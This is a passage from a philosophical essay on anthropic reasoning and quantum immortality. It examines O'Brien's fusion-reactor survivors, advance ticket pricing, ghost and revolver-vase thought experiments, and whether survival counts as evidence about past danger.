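O'Brien imagines a society that has much more experience of survival and gets almost all its energy from a new kind of fusion reactor. After the reactors have run for more than twenty years, physicists find that their best theory, which has passed every test, implies that the reactors should cause vacuum decay within minutes. Nobody can find a better theory. Scientists eventually agree that the many-worlds interpretation is true, that the reactors constantly destroy humanity, and that people remember only the branches that escaped.

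People who think they should expect to die are terrified at first, but they cannot stay terrified while daily life is safe and comfortable. Closing the reactors at once would cause famine and war, and closing them gradually seems inconsistent if each hour brings almost certain destruction, so in the end nobody acts. Many people come to expect survival, and their children grow up with the idea. O'Brien says this attitude wins for economic, social and psychological reasons, not because the argument for it is better. But he thinks no objective fact settles what they should expect, so it matters which attitude people can live with.

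A simpler explanation for the survivors' history is that the theory is wrong. Twenty years contain about 2.1 million periods of five minutes. If the reactors destroyed the world once every five minutes on average, the surviving branches would have less than 1/10^900,000 of the original weight. Even a very slight initial suspicion that the theory was wrong should therefore become near certainty. O'Brien stipulates that nobody finds a better theory, but people can have good reason to think a theory is wrong before they have a replacement.

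This also casts doubt on his account of their calm. He points out that people naturally expect the future to be like the past. If that is why the survivors are calm, they may have stopped believing in the danger but still mind death.

Suppose instead that the danger is real and they know it. Every survivor has twenty years of safe memories, whether running the reactors was wise or reckless, so their conversion results from selection and is not evidence that they chose well. The lucky survivors of a single world would have the same memories and could grow just as calm, but few people would take their calm as a reason to build the reactors.

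The forum post *Quantum immortality sounds exactly like the mythical hell* makes a similar point with an imaginary pill that causes violent diarrhoea and makes anyone who takes it believe that taking it was a good idea. Everyone who has taken it will recommend it, but the person deciding whether to take it has no reason to listen. The comparison with O'Brien's survivors is imperfect because no drug changed their opinions, but in both cases the choice helps ensure that anyone able to judge it afterwards will approve.

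O'Brien expects critics to call the survivors freak observers, misled by extraordinary luck. He suggests that we may be the unfortunate ones, since we have to judge quantum suicide without having experienced it. He also says that nobody can be misled if there is no objective truth about what to expect. These replies are a reasonable defence of the survivors' values, but how much branch weight the reactors destroy is a matter of fact, and surviving could easily mislead people about it.

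He rejects the charge that the survivors are merely showing normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that life will go on as usual, and argues that their adjustment reveals their real preferences. The story is a poor test of this because they cannot stop the reactors without causing a disaster. Offering them an equally cheap source of energy known to be safe would be more revealing. If they switched, that would show they still care about the branches on which they die.

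O'Brien also discusses diachronic consistency, an axiom in Wallace's derivation of the Born rule that requires a rational agent's preferences to stay consistent over time. People who convert seem to violate it. O'Brien answers that most of their successors, by weight, are dead and have no preferences, so it is unclear how the axiom applies. He then suggests applying it only to the survivors, which would favour the attitude they end up with. But the survivors' consistency cannot settle the dispute, because the dispute is about whether to consult only survivors.

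### A price fixed in advance

An agent can test its estimates better by making plans before the danger begins. The device in the opening example is equally likely to be harmless or deadly. Before the first use, the agent decides what price *p* it should pay, after surviving ten uses, for a ticket worth 1 if the device is deadly and nothing otherwise. If the agent dies, there is no sale.

| Outcome | Probability beforehand | Gain from buying |
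|---|---|---|
| Deadly device, agent survives | 1/2048 | 1 − *p* |
| Deadly device, agent dies | 1023/2048 | 0 |
| Harmless device | 1/2 | −*p* |

The expected gain is (1 − *p*)/2048 − *p*/2, which is zero when *p* is 1/1025, the same as the probability given by the full update. After ten uses, an agent that ignores its survival still thinks the device has an even chance of being deadly, so it will pay up to 1/2. At that price, the plan to buy loses almost 0.25 on average. The agent can see this before the first use, so it has reason to forbid its later self to pay so much.

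An agent that counts only the outcomes in which it lives sets the same price. It removes the middle row and divides the expected gain by 1025/2048, its chance of surviving. Dividing changes the size of the gain but not the price at which the gain is zero. Buying the ticket doesn't affect whether the agent survives, so survival-conditioned choice doesn't change the decision and gives no support to the anthropic shadow.

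The result depends on averaging over all the surviving outcomes together. If the agent first assumes it will survive under each hypothesis and then averages over the hypotheses, it will pay 1/2. A believer in quantum immortality may be tempted to do this because she expects to survive whichever hypothesis is true.

In *Quantum Immortality*, Miller and Turchin raise this problem for someone who thinks artificial intelligence will probably kill everyone. If she is sure to survive, it will be either through unlikely luck or because the danger was small. They ask whether she can therefore bet that it is small. Suppose she assigns a probability of 0.9 to a danger that only 1% of the branch weight would survive, and 0.1 to there being no danger. About 92% of the surviving weight then belongs to the harmless case. If only her survivors will settle the bet, 0.92 is a fair price for a ticket worth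 1 if there was no danger. If she assumes survival separately under each hypothesis, she will offer only 0.1. The higher price does not mean the danger is any less likely now. It is fair even for someone who expects to die, because only survivors pay or collect.

### The argument from reflective inconsistency

A forum essay uses advance planning to argue that the anthropic shadow is *reflectively inconsistent*, meaning that someone who reasons by it would decide, on reflection, to stop. In the essay's thought experiment, an agent becomes a ghost that can do nothing, instead of dying. The agent values this state the same as death, so every plan has the same expected value as before. But the agent now exists in every outcome, so death no longer removes any outcomes from the sample. The best plan for an agent that might become a ghost therefore uses the full update, and because the expected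 values are the same, so does the best plan for an agent that might die.

One commenter objected that the choice would depend on what the ghost felt. The author replied that the ghost state begins only when all experience has ended, and by definition has the same value as death.

In the essay's example, a coin is equally likely to be fair or always to land on 0, and the agent dies if it lands on 1. Before each toss, the agent states a probability *q* that the result will be 1. A friend then receives 1000 × (1 − (*q* − *x*)²) cookies, where *x* is the result. This rule rewards accurate forecasts, and the friend gets the cookies even if the agent dies. After seven zeros, the best forecast is 1/258. An agent that ignored its survival as evidence would say 1/4, and planning to do so would get the friend about 30 fewer cookies on average from that toss alone.

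The ghost argument applies only to an agent that gives death a definite value and counts it, not to one that averages only over surviving outcomes. The ticket example extends the conclusion to the second kind of agent, because the ticket's price is the same for both.

### A game with a vase

Another forum essay replies that the shadow is real but not specific to death. Its example is a game with a six-chamber revolver aimed at a valuable vase. One to five chambers are loaded, but the player does not know how many. The player spins the drum before every shot, wins a reward for each empty chamber, and can stop at any time and keep the vase. The game ends when a bullet breaks the vase. While the game continues, the player can have seen only empty chambers, so the author concludes that the record of past shots contains no usable information.

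Commenters answered that the player does learn something, even if it rarely changes the best decision. With *n* loaded chambers and a reward of 1 for each shot the vase survives, playing until it breaks is worth (6 − *n*)/*n* on average. If *n* is equally likely to be 1 or 5, playing is worth 2.6, so a player whose vase is worth 4 should stop at once. But if someone forces the player to take one shot and the chamber is empty, the probability that *n* is 1 rises to 5/6, and playing on is worth 4.2. A player who ignored the empty chamber would keep the vase and get 0.2 less, on average, than by playing on.

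Surviving rounds of Russian roulette can't correct a player who was too willing to play at the start. Each empty chamber makes the game look safer, so if playing seemed worthwhile at first, it will seem even more so later. The player needs evidence from another source, such as an inspection of the gun.

The essay's second game seems to give within-hypothesis conditioning an advantage. Three chambers are loaded, some perhaps with blanks, and the player can see when a blank fires. If half the cartridges are blanks, players who survive 100 shots will typically have fired about 33 blanks. A player who conditions on survival can infer the correct proportion from this record. The full update instead favours the hypothesis that all the cartridges are blanks, because that hypothesis makes 33 blanks and no real bullets 2^33 times as likely.

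So in a dangerous game, the few long-term survivors would estimate the danger better by ignoring their survival. But only about three games in 10 trillion would last that long. If the two games were equally probable beforehand, a player with this record is about 8.6 billion times more likely to be in the safe game than the dangerous one. Ignoring survival can therefore be a bad rule for someone who does not know which game she is playing, even though it works well for lucky survivors of the dangerous one.

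### Dangers older than the agent

The planning argument applies most directly to agents that existed before the danger. Nobody could have fixed the price of a ticket before the first volcanic eruption on Earth. The paper that presents the ghost argument acknowledges this limit when discussing the doomsday argument, since nobody can remember and reflect on plans made before the universe began. An imagined earlier self might also have started with different probabilities.

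A person born after the Cold War faces a version of this problem. Someone born in 1940 could have made plans before the Cuban Missile Crisis, but someone born in 1995 could not. If only the older person may learn from the absence of nuclear war, two people with the same historical records will disagree about the risk because of their birth dates. According to the ghost argument, it is unnatural to suppose that the danger changed when one was born. That is a good reason to think the older person's estimate applies to both, but it is no longer a proof based on the younger person's own plans.

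For dangers that predate humans, the case against the anthropic shadow depends on arguments such as Thomas's, which covers eruptions that happened before anyone existed to plan for them. Unlike the ticket example, his argument requires a view about how people should reason when they do not know who or where they are.

### Preferences that reflection leaves in place

An agent that pays 1/2 for the ticket loses by its own standards, which shows that its estimate is mistaken. The ticket does not reveal whether an agent cares only about futures in which it survives, because such an agent can know exactly how likely it is to die and still accept a lethal gamble.

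In the gun game in *No Anthropic Evidence*, it is easy to mistake a player's preference for a belief. Planning to quit after ten heads increases the player's overall risk of death by 1/4096, so a player who wants to minimise that risk should continue. One commenter describes a player with many copies, all facing the same gun, who might reasonably choose to quit. If the gun is loaded, continuing kills almost all the copies, while the plan to quit saves 1/4096 of them. If it is empty, continuing saves them all, while the plan to quit kills 3/4096 of them. A player who considers the two cases equally likely will prefer to quit if she values saving a few copies when nearly all the others die more than three times as much as saving the same number when nearly all the others live. She can prefer this without treating ten heads as evidence that the gun is loaded.

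An agent can still discover by reflection that a preference is hard to follow consistently. In the earlier choice between X, Y and C, the survival-conditioned agent planned to take Y but would take X when the time came. It could prevent this by binding itself to Y beforehand. That would preserve its original ranking but not show that this ranking was better than the later one.

People in O'Brien's society could do the same. Before they grew used to the reactors, those who feared destruction could pass a law to shut them down on a fixed date. Those who expected to survive could make it illegal to shut them down. Either law might bind the next generation, even if the group that passed it had the worse reasons.
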